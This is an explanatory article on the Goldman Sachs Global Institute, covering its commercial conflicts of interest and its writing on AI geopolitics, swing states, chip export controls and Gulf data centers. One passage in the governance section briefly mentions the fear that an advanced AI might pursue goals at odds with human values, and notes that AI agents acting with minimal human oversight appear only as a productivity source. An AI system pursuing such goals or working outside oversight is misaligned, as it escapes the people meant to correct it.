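# The Goldman Sachs Global Institute and its writing on AI geopolitics

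## What the institute is, who runs it and how it serves the bank

The Goldman Sachs Global Institute is a unit of the American investment bank Goldman Sachs. It advises the bank's clients on geopolitics and technology, and publishes papers, articles and interviews on the same subjects. Jared Cohen and George Lee have led it since its launch on October 26, 2023. Cohen came to the bank from Google and had earlier worked at the State Department, and Lee is a longtime technology banker. The Financial Times reported in *Goldman Sachs enters geopolitical advice business* that the institute would begin with geopolitical tension and the disruption caused by AI. Much of the institute's writing since then has dealt with the overlap between the two: which countries will build and host AI, on whose terms, and whether the spending will pay off.

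A few terms recur in that writing. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialized chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Hyperscalers are the few companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, that run the largest cloud data centers. Export controls are government limits on selling goods abroad, here mainly US limits on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Sovereign AI is a state's effort to have AI models, chips or data centers under its own control. The institute also often uses two phrases of its own. "Geopolitical swing states" are countries that are not great powers but can tilt the balance between them. "Data center diplomacy" is Cohen's name for using foreign policy to decide which countries host the data centers that run AI.

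### From innovation office to institute

The institute grew out of an office with a commercial assignment. In July 2022 David Solomon, the bank's chief executive, told staff in a memo that he had hired Cohen to run a new Office of Applied Innovation with Lee. Both men would report directly to Solomon. Azhar (2022), in *Goldman hires Google exec to co-head applied innovation unit*, reported that Solomon hoped the office would connect employees' ideas with the bank's "global network of relationships". According to Banking Dive, he also wrote in the memo that the two men would "identify and advance commercial opportunities for the firm" where markets, geopolitics and technology were shifting.

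In June 2023, before the institute existed, Cohen and Lee discussed its themes of swing states, generative AI and regulation on a technology podcast, Metis Strategy's *Generative AI & Geopolitics* (2023). They were still heads of the innovation office. Goldman had formed a Global Markets Institute in 2004 to study how capital markets and public policy affect each other, and the Financial Times described the new body as its successor. Solomon said on a Goldman Sachs podcast that the bank had "reinvigorated" its institute and brought in Cohen because the subject would matter to clients.

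Goldman launched the institute in 2023, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had caught many companies unprepared. The launch memo's topics included the US-China relationship, wars in Europe and the Middle East, and shifting supply chains, according to Reuters in *Goldman Sachs forays into geopolitical advisory business* (2023). Cohen gave a broader reason for the timing in a CNN interview, *How Goldman Sachs is navigating a more turbulent world*. He argued that for most of twenty years, geopolitics had centered on the Middle East and the war on terror, and business could treat it as a niche. Once the center moved to Washington and Beijing, he said, every sector was exposed.

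The careers of the two heads explain much of what the institute writes about. According to his biography on Goldman Sachs' *Jared Cohen* page, Cohen served on the State Department's policy planning staff from 2006 to 2010, under Condoleezza Rice and then Hillary Clinton. He then advised Eric Schmidt at Google and in 2016 founded Jigsaw, a research unit at Google's parent company. He joined Goldman as a partner and sits on its management committee, which puts the institute close to the people who run the bank. Lee's background is in banking and technology. He rose from associate in 1994 to co-head of the group that advises technology, media and telecom companies, and later became co-chief information officer, according to a speaker's biography in CalPERS's *The New Operating Environment*, prepared for a session at the California public employees' pension fund.

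### How it differs from Goldman Sachs Research, think tanks and Lazard

Goldman Sachs Research, formally Global Investment Research, is a separate division whose analysts publish forecasts and ratings for investors. It typically produces numbers, such as the estimate of spending by the four largest hyperscalers that appears in Reuters' *Private infra, real estate capital to play larger financing role* (2026). The institute mostly publishes arguments, and the bank distinguishes between the two in writing. Goldman Sachs' *Navigating Tomorrow* (2025), an account of that year's summits, ends with a disclaimer that the institute prepared the document and that it "is not a product of Goldman Sachs Global Investment Research". The opinions in it may not be the bank's and should not be used as a basis for trading. When a news story uses the phrase "Goldman says", it is therefore worth checking which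 part of the bank is being quoted.

The institute and Research do mix in public. Lee hosts a podcast series on AI with Allison Nathan, a senior strategist at Research, and their guest on an episode recorded in May 2026 came from the bank's asset management arm (Goldman Sachs' *AI Exchanges*, 2026). Listeners hear three parts of the firm in one friendly conversation, and the disclaimer does little to help them remember which is which.

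Unlike the institute, university centers and nonprofit think tanks do not exist to help a parent company win business, though they rely on grants, gifts or endowments and their donors' interests can affect the work. "The goal here isn't to create another think-tank," Cohen told the Financial Times at the launch. He wanted "useful, actionable and commercial insights for our clients". On its *Global Institute* web page, Goldman Sachs offers clients "strategic advice and partnerships" and promises "analysis and commercial opportunities".

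Clients pay nothing for access. Goldman presumably benefits later, when a company that found the advice useful chooses a bank for its next share sale or acquisition. Some of the service resembles the work of a think tank. Before the launch, Goldman tried out tabletop simulations, in which participants work through an imagined crisis. They covered how tension in the Taiwan Strait would affect the chip industry and how a ceasefire in Ukraine might come about. *Goldman Sachs Gets Into the Geopolitical Advice Game*, an item in the newsletter The Daily Upside, doubted that anyone knew quite what the new unit was and said Cohen's explanation left "quite a lot to the imagination".

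Lazard, a smaller firm that advises on mergers and manages money, opened a geopolitical advisory unit before Goldman did, in 2022, about six months after the invasion of Ukraine. Its recruits include the retired admiral William McRaven, the retired general John Abizaid and Jami Miscik, a former CIA deputy director of intelligence (Lazard, 2023). On its *Geopolitical Advisory* page, Lazard offers corporate leaders and boards "bespoke analysis", with risk assessments and scenario forecasts. Goldman's institute also does private client work, but seems from the outside to rely more on signed essays and large events.

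### Whom it reaches

The institute's events draw speakers whom most research institutes would struggle to book. At Goldman's first Global Affairs Summit, held with the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, Cohen interviewed Solomon, Goldman's chief executive (Goldman Sachs, 2024). Solomon said the firm did not need an answer to everything, and that "our job and our business" was to have an understanding that would help clients.

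By the end of 2024 the institute's events drew more senior guests. At the New York summit Cohen and Lee hosted William Burns, then director of the CIA, and in London Dmytro Kuleba, Ukraine's former foreign minister, gave the closing talk, according to Goldman Sachs (2024). Sir Alex Younger, a former chief of the British intelligence service MI6 who had advised the bank for three years, co-hosted the London meeting. In 2025 Cohen interviewed Sheikh Mohammed bin Abdulrahman Al Thani, Qatar's prime minister and foreign minister, in New York. In London that year, Younger interviewed Sir Richard Moore, who had led MI6 until 2025. Yasmin Green, who now runs Jigsaw, helped lead the London session on AI.

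Investors are another audience. In July 2026 the board of CalPERS, which invests the retirement savings of California's public employees, had Cohen and Lee on its program. CalPERS described the talk as covering how geopolitics, technology and markets now continuously shape one another, and why successful institutions will need to handle them within "a single operating framework". Much the same argument could be made for having the institute. CalPERS also introduced the speakers with the description of the institute from the bank's website.

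Cohen and Lee have also written, together or separately, for *Foreign Policy*, *TIME* and the *New York Times*. In April 2025 Cohen was the guest on the podcast *FP Live*, discussing the AI economy and the role of swing states in it. Foreign Policy disclosed in the show notes that the episode was part of a series "brought to you by the Goldman Sachs Global Institute", and recommended two of Cohen's own articles for the magazine. The magazine had already published those articles and might well have invited Cohen anyway, but because Cohen co-heads the sponsor, listeners cannot treat the invitation as an independent judgment of the work.

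All this is good evidence of access. Senior officials think meeting Goldman's clients is worth their time, and the institute can put an argument before people who direct large sums of money. But guest lists and agendas don't show influence, which would require evidence that a minister or a pension board decided something differently after hearing Cohen or Lee. The bank's connections are also much older than the institute. The Financial Times recalled the nickname "Government Sachs" and alumni including Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, and Hank Paulson, the former US treasury secretary. Cohen told the paper that his regular contact with world leaders informs the institute's analysis.

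### The conflict of interest

There is ample public evidence that Goldman earns money from the AI build-out in several ways. The institute writes about the conditions under which that build-out goes ahead.

The largest sums come from taking AI companies public. Goldman and Morgan Stanley were the lead managers of Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026, which raised about $93.5 billion before costs (Anthropic, 2026). Goldman also held the top position among the banks that sold shares in SpaceX, the rocket and AI company. Before those shares began trading, Tully (2026), in *SpaceX lowballed its bankers on fees*, estimated that 23 banks would split roughly $646 million in fees but stood to earn more from trading commissions. Banks usually price new shares somewhat below what the market will pay. The lead bank decides which funds receive them, and those funds return part of their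 quick profit by paying the bank more in commissions than their trades cost to execute. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies such offerings, told Tully that about 30 percent of first-day gains typically come back this way. If SpaceX rose 20 percent on its first day, that would mean over $5 billion, with Goldman the main beneficiary. Banks earn more from this practice when investors are keener on AI.

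Goldman is also an owner and a lender in the AI industry. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) lists the bank as a founding partner of a firm that will install Anthropic's models in mid-sized businesses. Small (2026), in *Anthropic Just Unveiled a $1.5 Billion AI Joint Venture*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* figure of $150 million for Goldman's stake. In August 2026 the bank joined five investment firms in a $500 billion platform to finance AI compute, built around the chipmaker Nvidia. Solomon said Nvidia's chief executive "approached us with the idea", a remark that The Next Web's *Goldman Sachs is courting investors on Nvidia’s $500bn AI-compute financing deal* treats as a banker's natural response to a high-fee mandate. Bloomberg's *Goldman Helps Lead Financing for 5-Gigawatt Texas AI Power Sites* (2025) covers a project to build gas-fired plants for data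 centers near Dallas. When a Goldman fund bought QScale, a Canadian data center company, in May 2026, the announcement (Goldman Sachs, 2026) cited the momentum of sovereign AI, a trend that another part of the bank analyzes for the public, as one reason the timing was good.

An agreement with Qatar shows how close the institute's guests can be to the bank's clients. In January 2026 the Qatar Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, set a target of investing $25 billion in Goldman's funds and alongside them. Its chief executive named AI and digital infrastructure among the attractions. In return, Goldman agreed to enlarge its Doha office and seek a role advising on Qatar's economy and capital markets (Goldman Sachs, 2026). The agreement was a memorandum of understanding, still subject to conditions. It came two months after the bank published its account of Cohen's interview with Qatar's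 prime minister, but the timing proves little, since deals of this size usually take longer than that to arrange.

There is little criticism of the institute by name. The closest is from Marko Papic, chief strategist at BCA Research, who was discussing JPMorgan's new geopolitics center and big banks in general. McKenna (2025), in *JPMorgan launches ‘lean and mean’ geopolitics arm*, reports that Papic doubts a bank can write independently about countries where it does business. "Will they be able to participate in the next bond auction?" he asked. He also suspected that former officials who had spent their careers defending American interests would see the world narrowly. BCA sells its own research, so Papic is a competitor. Both worries largely apply to Goldman too. A paper that judged Qatar or its neighbors to be unsafe hosts for American AI would be awkward for a bank that is expanding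 in Doha, and Cohen used to work at the State Department.

None of these documents shows a banker altering an institute paper, but they do establish a fairly general motive. Goldman gains from data centers in Texas and Quebec as well as from Gulf money, so it benefits from a lot of construction, almost anywhere, paid for with outside capital. This interest would probably influence the institute's choice of subjects and how much space each risk gets more than it would lead to false statements.

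In the institute's defense, it hides very little. Cohen and Lee sign their essays with their Goldman titles, and the bank advertises the commercial purpose on its website. Derek Chollet, who runs JPMorgan's center, called Papic's worry about former officials fair and told McKenna that "our job is to call it as we see it". The arrangement also has an advantage, because a bank that raises money for power plants and data centers learns what they cost, how long they take and what worries lenders, which few professors know. Cohen gave CNN the example of a paper on critical minerals that explained step by step why the supply chain is hard to diversify, however much governments want to. The paper's conclusion makes no government look good, and readers can check the facts behind it.

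The institute discloses less than it first appears to, however. The disclaimers on the summit articles cover trading, advice and liability, but they don't list the bank's dealings with the countries and companies discussed. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, requires equity research reports to disclose whether the analyst's firm has earned investment banking fees from the company in the past year. The institute's essays are not equity research, so readers must piece together such connections from press releases. Practical knowledge gives the institute the most authority on cost, finance and construction, and much less on which foreign governments Washington should trust with advanced chips, a question in which some of the bank's clients have a great deal at stake.

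## Swing states and the US-China race, from the 2023 papers to 2026

The institute's work on AI grew out of *The rise of geopolitical swing states*, a paper mostly about other subjects that Cohen published in May 2023, five months before the institute launched. It set out which countries he thought could tilt the balance between the United States and China. To qualify, a country must be relatively stable and have a global agenda "independent of Washington and Beijing" and the means to pursue it. These countries choose between the two powers issue by issue, a strategy Cohen calls multi-alignment. India, his main example, signed new defense and technology agreements with the United States while its imports from Russia rose by almost 400 percent, much of that in discounted oil. Singapore kept its deep ties to China but joined the financial sanctions on Russia.

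Cohen sorted these countries into four overlapping groups. Some hold a strong position in a supply chain, such as Taiwan in advanced chips, Chile in lithium and Morocco in phosphates. Others, such as Vietnam and Mexico, attract factories that companies want closer to home or in friendlier places. The Gulf monarchies, Norway and Singapore have capital to invest abroad. The last group is rich countries, including Germany, France and South Korea, whose leaders have global ambitions of their own. Cohen had left that group out when he described the idea in March on the Goldman Sachs podcast episode *Navigating the new geopolitical and technology landscape* (2023). Adding it brought in several close American allies. Congo has the world's largest cobalt deposits, but Cohen excluded it because of its conflicts and corruption.

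Cohen's advice to companies is brief. He says they should watch how swing states handle Washington and Beijing and adjust accordingly, look for investment themes such as the Gulf's rise as a source of capital, and study how other businesses are moving supply chains to countries that can deal with both sides. He offers little guidance for companies that have already built a factory when the host government changes its position.

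World Politics Review's *At the G-20, Look to the Swing States* had already applied the term to Brazil, India, Indonesia and Turkey around the time of the 2011 summit in Cannes. A year later Kliman and Fontaine (2012) wrote *Global Swing States*, a long report on the same four countries for two think tanks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the German Marshall Fund, and drew the same comparison with American elections. All four countries were democracies with large, growing economies. Kliman and Fontaine wanted Washington to enlist them in support of the international order, meaning the existing rules on trade, finance, the seas, nuclear weapons and human rights. Kardaş (2012) remarked that the argument was logical "from the perspective of extending U.S. tenure at global leadership" but needed widening. Cohen quotes Fontaine on NATO but doesn't mention the 2012 report. The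 forerunner he cites is 1996 work on "pivotal states" by the historian Paul Kennedy and others.

Cohen's version changed both the test and the audience. Kliman and Fontaine asked whether a country would support the existing order, and they wrote for US policymakers. Cohen asked what a country has that the great powers want, and he wrote largely for businesses. A monarchy with money could now qualify, and so could a small country with one indispensable company. The idea found readers quickly. The National's *For the world's swing countries, all geopolitics is local* (2023) discussed it in the Emirati press within days, and an Indian news site built an explainer around it, StratNews Global's *What Are Swing States?*

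### Eight countries and a short window

At the end of the year, Cohen and Lee (2023) applied the idea to AI in *The generative world order*. They call the period that began with ChatGPT's release in November 2022 "the inter-AI years" and expect it to last "a few years at most". During this period, leaders can still choose how to develop and govern AI. Afterward, changing course will be harder because countries will have settled on strategies and formed blocs, and developers will have built particular norms and standards into their systems.

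Smaller powers can influence those choices if they have at least one of four capabilities:

- economic or regulatory power over how companies develop and sell technology
- a distinctive base of AI technology and talent
- companies that control a chokepoint in the supply chain
- a clear national AI strategy, with the will and the capital to carry it out

Cohen and Lee name eight key players. Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the leading-edge chips that advanced AI needs. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and Japan and South Korea have chip and equipment companies that the great powers depend on. The United Kingdom and Israel have researchers and start-ups. The United Arab Emirates has money, a national strategy and its own Arabic-language models, while India has a vast population and a growing share of AI research. Cohen and Lee treat the European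 Union separately, as a bloc that leads on regulation but not on innovation.

"Swing state" is an odd name for most of these countries. Britain and the Netherlands belong to NATO, Japan and South Korea have defense treaties with the United States, and Taiwan relies on American support against China. None of them is likely to align its AI industry with China. Only India and the Emirates look much like countries that either Washington or Beijing could win over. CNAS's updated list, in *Global Swing States* (2025), consists of Brazil, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, so only India is on both lists. In *Fluid Alliances in a Multipolarizing World*, an essay for the German Marshall Fund, de Hoop Scheffer complains that the West too often lumps swing states together. The concept is also of little help in forecasting. Cohen calls these countries "sometimes unpredictable",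 and neither paper gave readers in 2023 a way to judge whether the Emirates would lean toward Washington or Beijing on AI.

The best answer to this objection is that the idea concerns leverage more than loyalty. The Netherlands agreed to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China, as Washington wanted. But roughly eight months passed between the Dutch announcement and the rules taking effect, and Chinese companies used the time to stock up, according to a US congressional commission that Cohen and Lee quote. The Dutch never seemed likely to change sides, but their timetable affected what the controls achieved. Companies can therefore use the label to decide which governments to watch, but they still need people who know each country to forecast what those governments will do. Kliman and Fontaine had specified that their own term "does not suggest an emerging bloc". The list is useful,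 but less so than the comparison with elections implies.

Some analysts doubt that the middle powers will matter so much. JPMorganChase's geopolitics center, in *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), treats AI competition as a contest between the American and Chinese systems. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal warns that middle powers will never catch up if building models keeps requiring huge amounts of energy, compute and capital, and AI begins to improve itself. That would be worst for countries hoping to build their own models, while the leaders would need Taiwan's chips and the Netherlands' chipmaking machines even more than they do now.

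### Large models or small ones

Cohen and Lee center their paper on much the same condition. They think most arguments about who controls AI, including those over export controls and open-source models, depend on whether progress will come from ever-larger models or whether smaller ones will be enough.

If larger models keep outperforming smaller ones, each generation will need more compute than the last, and only a few companies will be able to afford to build one, just as only a few can make the most advanced chips. Governments will have few firms to supervise, and the enormous data centers of expensive processors those firms need will be an obvious place to apply rules. Export controls will be effective because a country that cannot buy the chips will fall behind.

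If small models adapted to particular tasks are good enough for most purposes, many companies and states could build what they need on modest hardware. Power would be less concentrated, but more people could misuse the technology. A ban on the newest chips would achieve less because older ones would be enough, as they already are for missile guidance.

Cohen and Lee took continued growth in scale as the default because it had worked for a decade, but they also gave reasons for doubt. Small models already handled many tasks and were easier to refine, developers had used up most of the text on the open web, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun expected systems that predict the next word to reach a plateau in reasoning. Export controls could also weaken as computing shifted from training (building models) to inference (running them for users). Cohen and Lee expected inference to become the larger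 share of AI computing, and they thought less advanced hardware could handle it.

Cohen and Lee wrote that, "for now", China "faces an uphill battle" in training large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT. This was partly because the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Chinese developers also had to satisfy censors, which often meant training on smaller and more restricted data. A government crackdown on technology companies had made investors and founders nervous. But Cohen and Lee also pointed to a new Huawei phone with an advanced processor, which a Chinese manufacturer had made with foreign equipment already in the country. They still put China two generations behind the best chips.

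### Governance, with little on misalignment

Cohen and Lee think comprehensive global rules for AI are probably unrealistic, at least in the short term, because too many companies and governments are involved, the technology spreads too easily, and all of them have strong reasons to outcompete each other. They dismiss a pause in development on the same grounds. They consider arms control a poor model because companies rather than states lead in AI and sell it cheaply to almost anyone. They expect more from cooperation among like-minded countries, such as the process the G7 began in Hiroshima. They also suggest a "T-12" of technologically advanced democracies and support a scientific panel on AI modeled on the UN's climate panel.

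This is a reasonable guess about which talks will produce documents, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of the paper. A club of democracies would exclude the Emirates, one of the eight countries Cohen and Lee consider most important, and could not bind China.

Excluding China matters most for existential risk, the danger Cohen and Lee discuss least. They give it one two-sentence bullet point, which attributes to "many investors and experts" the fear that a sufficiently advanced AI might pursue goals at odds with human values. Cohen and Lee don't say how likely they think this is or how it might happen. Elsewhere they note that the "black box" nature of AI systems makes their behavior hard to predict and unintended consequences hard to manage, and that smaller, specialized models can be easier to audit. If the fear is justified, a misaligned system built in Beijing would threaten Americans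 as much as one built in California, and an agreement among friendly countries would cover only half the problem. Cohen and Lee urge leaders to use a brief window well, but they might also have asked whether racing during that window makes a misaligned system more likely.

### The position in late 2026

Chinese developers remain close behind the Americans. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months and by at least four. A later measure puts them closer. On December 3, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best proprietary models. Kimi is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. The best American open-weight model,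 from Amazon, was 177 days behind.

The gap looks smaller when measured in percentages. Stanford University's AI Index put the top American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). Using a different ranking, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 10 to 15 percent over the previous year (ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). These figures fit with a lag of several months, because scores bunch together near the top of a test and the last few points can take a long time to gain.

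The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private figure probably deserves more weight, because developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the leading open-weight model is also Chinese in cybersecurity, where the national-security case for chip controls is strongest. China did face an uphill battle, then, and has done fairly well, but the forecast included the words "for now", which made it consistent with almost any result.

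The effect of the export controls is harder to establish. They seem to have limited China's supply of compute. Segal gives the United States about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the large groups of chips that train and run AI, and China 15 percent, as of May 2025. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts say that Chinese companies have responded with leaner methods, which sometimes reduce performance. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in critical technologies. A fivefold advantage in hardware has produced a lead of only several months in models. Nobody knows how the two countries would compare if China had been free to buy every chip it wanted, but it might well have drawn level.

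The choice between large and small models turned out to be false, because both spread. Cohen and Lee had paired large models with closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers, and small models with open ones. That was a fair description in 2023. On a composite of four tests in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, Meta's open Llama 2 scored 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. But in July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) describes it as the first open-weight model larger than the original GPT-4 and reports that one independent index ranked it third in the world.

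Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a small model that runs on a phone without a signal and diagnoses disease in cassava plants for farmers in East Africa. The four highest-scoring models in Mozilla's September ranking were closed, and the next four were open. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) forecasts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive, automated work, while closed ones can dominate some harder tasks.

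A large open model weakens the reasoning about chokepoints. The 2023 paper treated the cost of making the best models and the question of who can get them afterward as one issue. Few organizations can afford to train a system the size of Kimi K3, so chips remain a chokepoint at that stage. Once Moonshot publishes the model, export controls can't undo its release. Running it for millions of users still takes a great deal of hardware, so the controls can still limit mainly how widely a country uses advanced AI, rather than whether it has any. Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

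### What Cohen changed in 2026

In *The Complicated Stakes of the AI Race Between the U.S. and China*, a February 2026 essay for TIME, Cohen replaced his earlier picture of a single race with several. Companies compete to build the best open model and the best closed one, and he called the difference between the two "often more commercial than technical", which implicitly weakens the 2023 pairing. American laboratories are pursuing artificial general intelligence, while China prioritizes putting AI into cars, robots and consumer products, though each country also does some of what the other does.

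Cohen still expected scale to matter. He suggested that Chinese models had kept up partly because American developers were slow to move to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Once they had trained on those, "the scaling laws are likely to reassert themselves" and China might fall further behind. For months, however, the gap was at record lows by Bloomberg Intelligence's measure. The autumn figures are mixed, so he could still prove right. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. On another measure, the gap seems to have widened. In September, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on one widely used index. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported a gap of 11 to 12 points on what appears to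 be the same index. The index's compilers revise it from time to time, so the two numbers may not be comparable, and Mozilla observes that the gap resets with every round of releases.

Cohen's sense of timing has changed more than he acknowledges. In 2023 he and Lee gave leaders a window of a few years at most. In February 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, he wrote that "these are still early days". He also noted that governments had repeatedly tightened and loosened chip restrictions in recent months, which suggests that policy has not settled. Dependence on Taiwan and the Netherlands has proved more durable than any rule, but it predates that window.

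The TIME essay does not use the phrase "swing states", although a Goldman Sachs report revived it for AI in December 2026. Cohen appeals instead to democratic solidarity. In May 2023 he had written that "democracies versus autocracies" explained too little about a multi-aligned world. In the TIME essay he urges democratic societies to "compete together in every race" and says America's success is in the democratic world's interest, though he also counts on land and power in Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The earlier discussion of misalignment is gone, and agents that act "with minimal human oversight" appear only as a source of productivity.

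Cohen now treats electricity as America's main constraint, ahead of capital. Local rules and slow grid construction delay American data centers, while China could have 400 gigawatts of spare generating capacity by 2030, roughly four times the combined output of all US nuclear plants. He wrote that investors were already looking abroad for places to build.

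## Where to build data centers: allies, Gulf states and energy

Cohen had argued since October 2024 that some of America's AI would have to run abroad, because demand for hardware was outrunning the buildings and electricity that the United States could supply. He first made the case in a *Foreign Policy* essay, *The Next AI Debate Is About Geopolitics*, and extended it in late November on a Goldman Sachs podcast, *How AI could impact geopolitics* (2024). Governments can choose where data centers are built, unlike where oil is found. Since some host countries might later side with China, Cohen argued that Washington should treat the choice of host as a matter of foreign policy.

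About 3,000 of the world's 8,000 data centers were in the United States, Cohen said, and less than 3 percent of their space was vacant. Many of them supported ordinary cloud computing. AI needs a far more concentrated supply of power, and he thought refitting them would be too expensive or impractical. He estimated that the country needed at least another 35 gigawatts from sources that run around the clock, such as gas and nuclear plants. He saw no shortage of money or fuel, but local opposition, slow permits and an aging grid made it hard to get power to new sites. He said Washington had 12 to 18 months to decide where to build.

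The figures on buildings are weaker evidence than they look. A small server hall and an enormous campus each count as one data center, so Segal's estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of GPU cluster performance is a better guide to its position in AI. Low vacancy matters less if the existing buildings can't hold AI hardware. The argument depends on electricity, for which Cohen had better evidence. In a summary for clients, which ZeroHedge's *Geopolitics Of AI Infrastructure Becomes Next Debate* (2024) quotes at length, he cited a Goldman Sachs Research estimate that data centers used 3 percent of US power in 2022 and could use 8 percent by 2030. He also acknowledged that more efficient chips, abundant natural gas and reactivated nuclear plants could improve the outlook in the United States.

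### Which hosts Cohen favors

Cohen's data center diplomacy begins with a list of "able, willing, and trusted" partners. Governments and companies would then pool their capital and deal with security and privacy risks. His summary for clients recommends Canada, the Nordic countries, Japan and South Korea, and the Arab Gulf states. Canada has plenty of land with power and network connections, and shares intelligence with the United States. The Nordic countries offer green energy and a cool climate that makes servers cheaper to cool. Japan and South Korea are odd choices for absorbing excess power demand. Cohen praises their technology companies and Japan's spending on semiconductors but doesn't mention spare electricity, and both countries import most of their fuel. On the podcast he left them out and named Australia and France instead.

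Cohen was franker there about the drawbacks of each kind of host. Democracies such as Canada and Australia would stay on America's side, but they have much the same local politics as the United States and a poor record of building quickly at scale. Indonesia and Malaysia have cheap power, but he thought some of their capacity would very likely go to China, which would defeat the purpose.

He thought the Gulf states had the best attributes. They have cheap energy and empty land, and their rulers control the regulations and can build huge projects quickly. Under American pressure, some had removed Chinese-made hardware to qualify for chips. But he worried about how Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates might behave ten years later, with all that capacity on their soil and China still their largest trading partner. He still predicted a mix of democratic and Gulf hosts, "biased towards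 the Middle East".

The Gulf also offers money. Sovereign funds manage about $11.3 trillion worldwide, and five of the ten most active are based in the Gulf, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Goldman Institute calls for ‘data center diplomacy'*, a CNBC report on the essay. Gulf funds already back OpenAI and Anthropic. They could also pay for data centers in Texas or Alberta, so the case for Gulf sites has to depend on energy, land and speed.

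Cohen's fear about China is mostly about computing capacity, which a host can rent to a Chinese customer without moving any chips. Someone could also steal the models that run on the chips, but Cohen covers this only in a general call to address security risks. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* outlines a research program on such risks that aims to propose safeguards for governments, developers and investors. Anyone choosing a host by Cohen's criteria would also need that research, because a loyal government can still run a poorly guarded site.

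Cohen answered doubts about the Gulf for the short and medium term by pointing out that the most advanced chips required Washington's approval. The Gulf states therefore faced "a binary choice" between the United States and China, and they were choosing the United States. This considerably weakens the swing-state idea, because a country that can get an essential part from only one side can't play the two sides off against each other. The constraint may also last longer than he suggested, since chips become outdated quickly and a host that wants to stay current has to keep asking Washington for more.

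But the choice is binary only for hardware. A data center full of American chips can run a Chinese open-weight model such as Kimi, and its owner can change models far more easily than chips. A Gulf state could therefore depend on the United States for its hardware and on Chinese companies for much of its software.

Cohen also wrongly described a domestic Chinese program as international. On the podcast, he said that China was spending $6.1 billion on data center hubs "around the world" under an initiative called Eastern Data, Western Computing. The initiative sends data from China's crowded east to be processed in the west of the country, and NBC Los Angeles describes it as national. China may well compete for data centers abroad, but this program isn't evidence of it.

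### Chip rules and the Gulf deals

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for buying advanced AI chips. Canada, Japan, South Korea and most of the Nordic countries were among 18 allies with nearly unrestricted access. The Gulf states were in a large middle tier with limits on how many chips they could buy, and China remained barred. The tiers fairly closely matched Cohen's view of which countries to trust, but they would have made the quick Gulf build-out he expected much harder.

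The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, just before companies had to start complying. That same week President Trump toured the Gulf, and the United States and the Emirates announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Cohen had correctly predicted on the podcast that the new administration would probably lean toward the Middle East. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) describes such deals as a way of binding partners to one side's technology.

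Cohen had also expected chips to feature in any larger bargain in which Saudi Arabia normalized relations with Israel. Washington made its Gulf deals without such a bargain, offering one of its best inducements without securing normalization. In its November 2025 account of that year's summits, Goldman Sachs acknowledged that the region's conflict might have temporarily halted further normalization agreements.

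It is hard to credit the institute with any of this. The case for its influence rests on timing and resemblance, not on any official's acknowledgment, and the turn to the Gulf began before Cohen's essay. Microsoft had already invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42 in April 2024, according to *Nowhere to hide*, published in the newsletter Power Shift Chronicles. Other prominent people have also promoted the broader idea that AI underpins American power. *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, an essay in Programmable Mutter, describes Eric Schmidt, Cohen's former boss at Google, as perhaps the most influential American foreign policy thinker of the early century. It also argues that the stories about AI and American power are both "crumbling".

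*Foreign Policy* later published Cohen's *The AI Economy's Massive Vulnerability*, which FP Live recommended, and *The New Wealth of Nations*, which he wrote with Lee. ZeroHedge, a market blog, cited the 2024 essay in support of its investment theme of "powering up America" and said that most of its own picks had dramatically outperformed the market.

Construction in the Gulf has lagged behind the announcements. HUMAIN, an AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund founded in May 2025, is supposed to have 1.9 gigawatts of data centers by 2030 and 6.6 gigawatts by 2034. Power Shift Chronicles uses about 250 megawatts, the amount covered by a financing agreement worth up to $1.2 billion, as the concrete figure for 2026, and warns that announced targets in the Gulf have often slipped. Those 250 megawatts are less than 1 percent of the 35 gigawatts Cohen said America needed. The Gulf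 can build quickly by the standards of democracies, but even if HUMAIN meets its 2030 target and the Emirates finish the whole Abu Dhabi campus, the two together would come to about a fifth of the 35 gigawatts.

### The war with Iran

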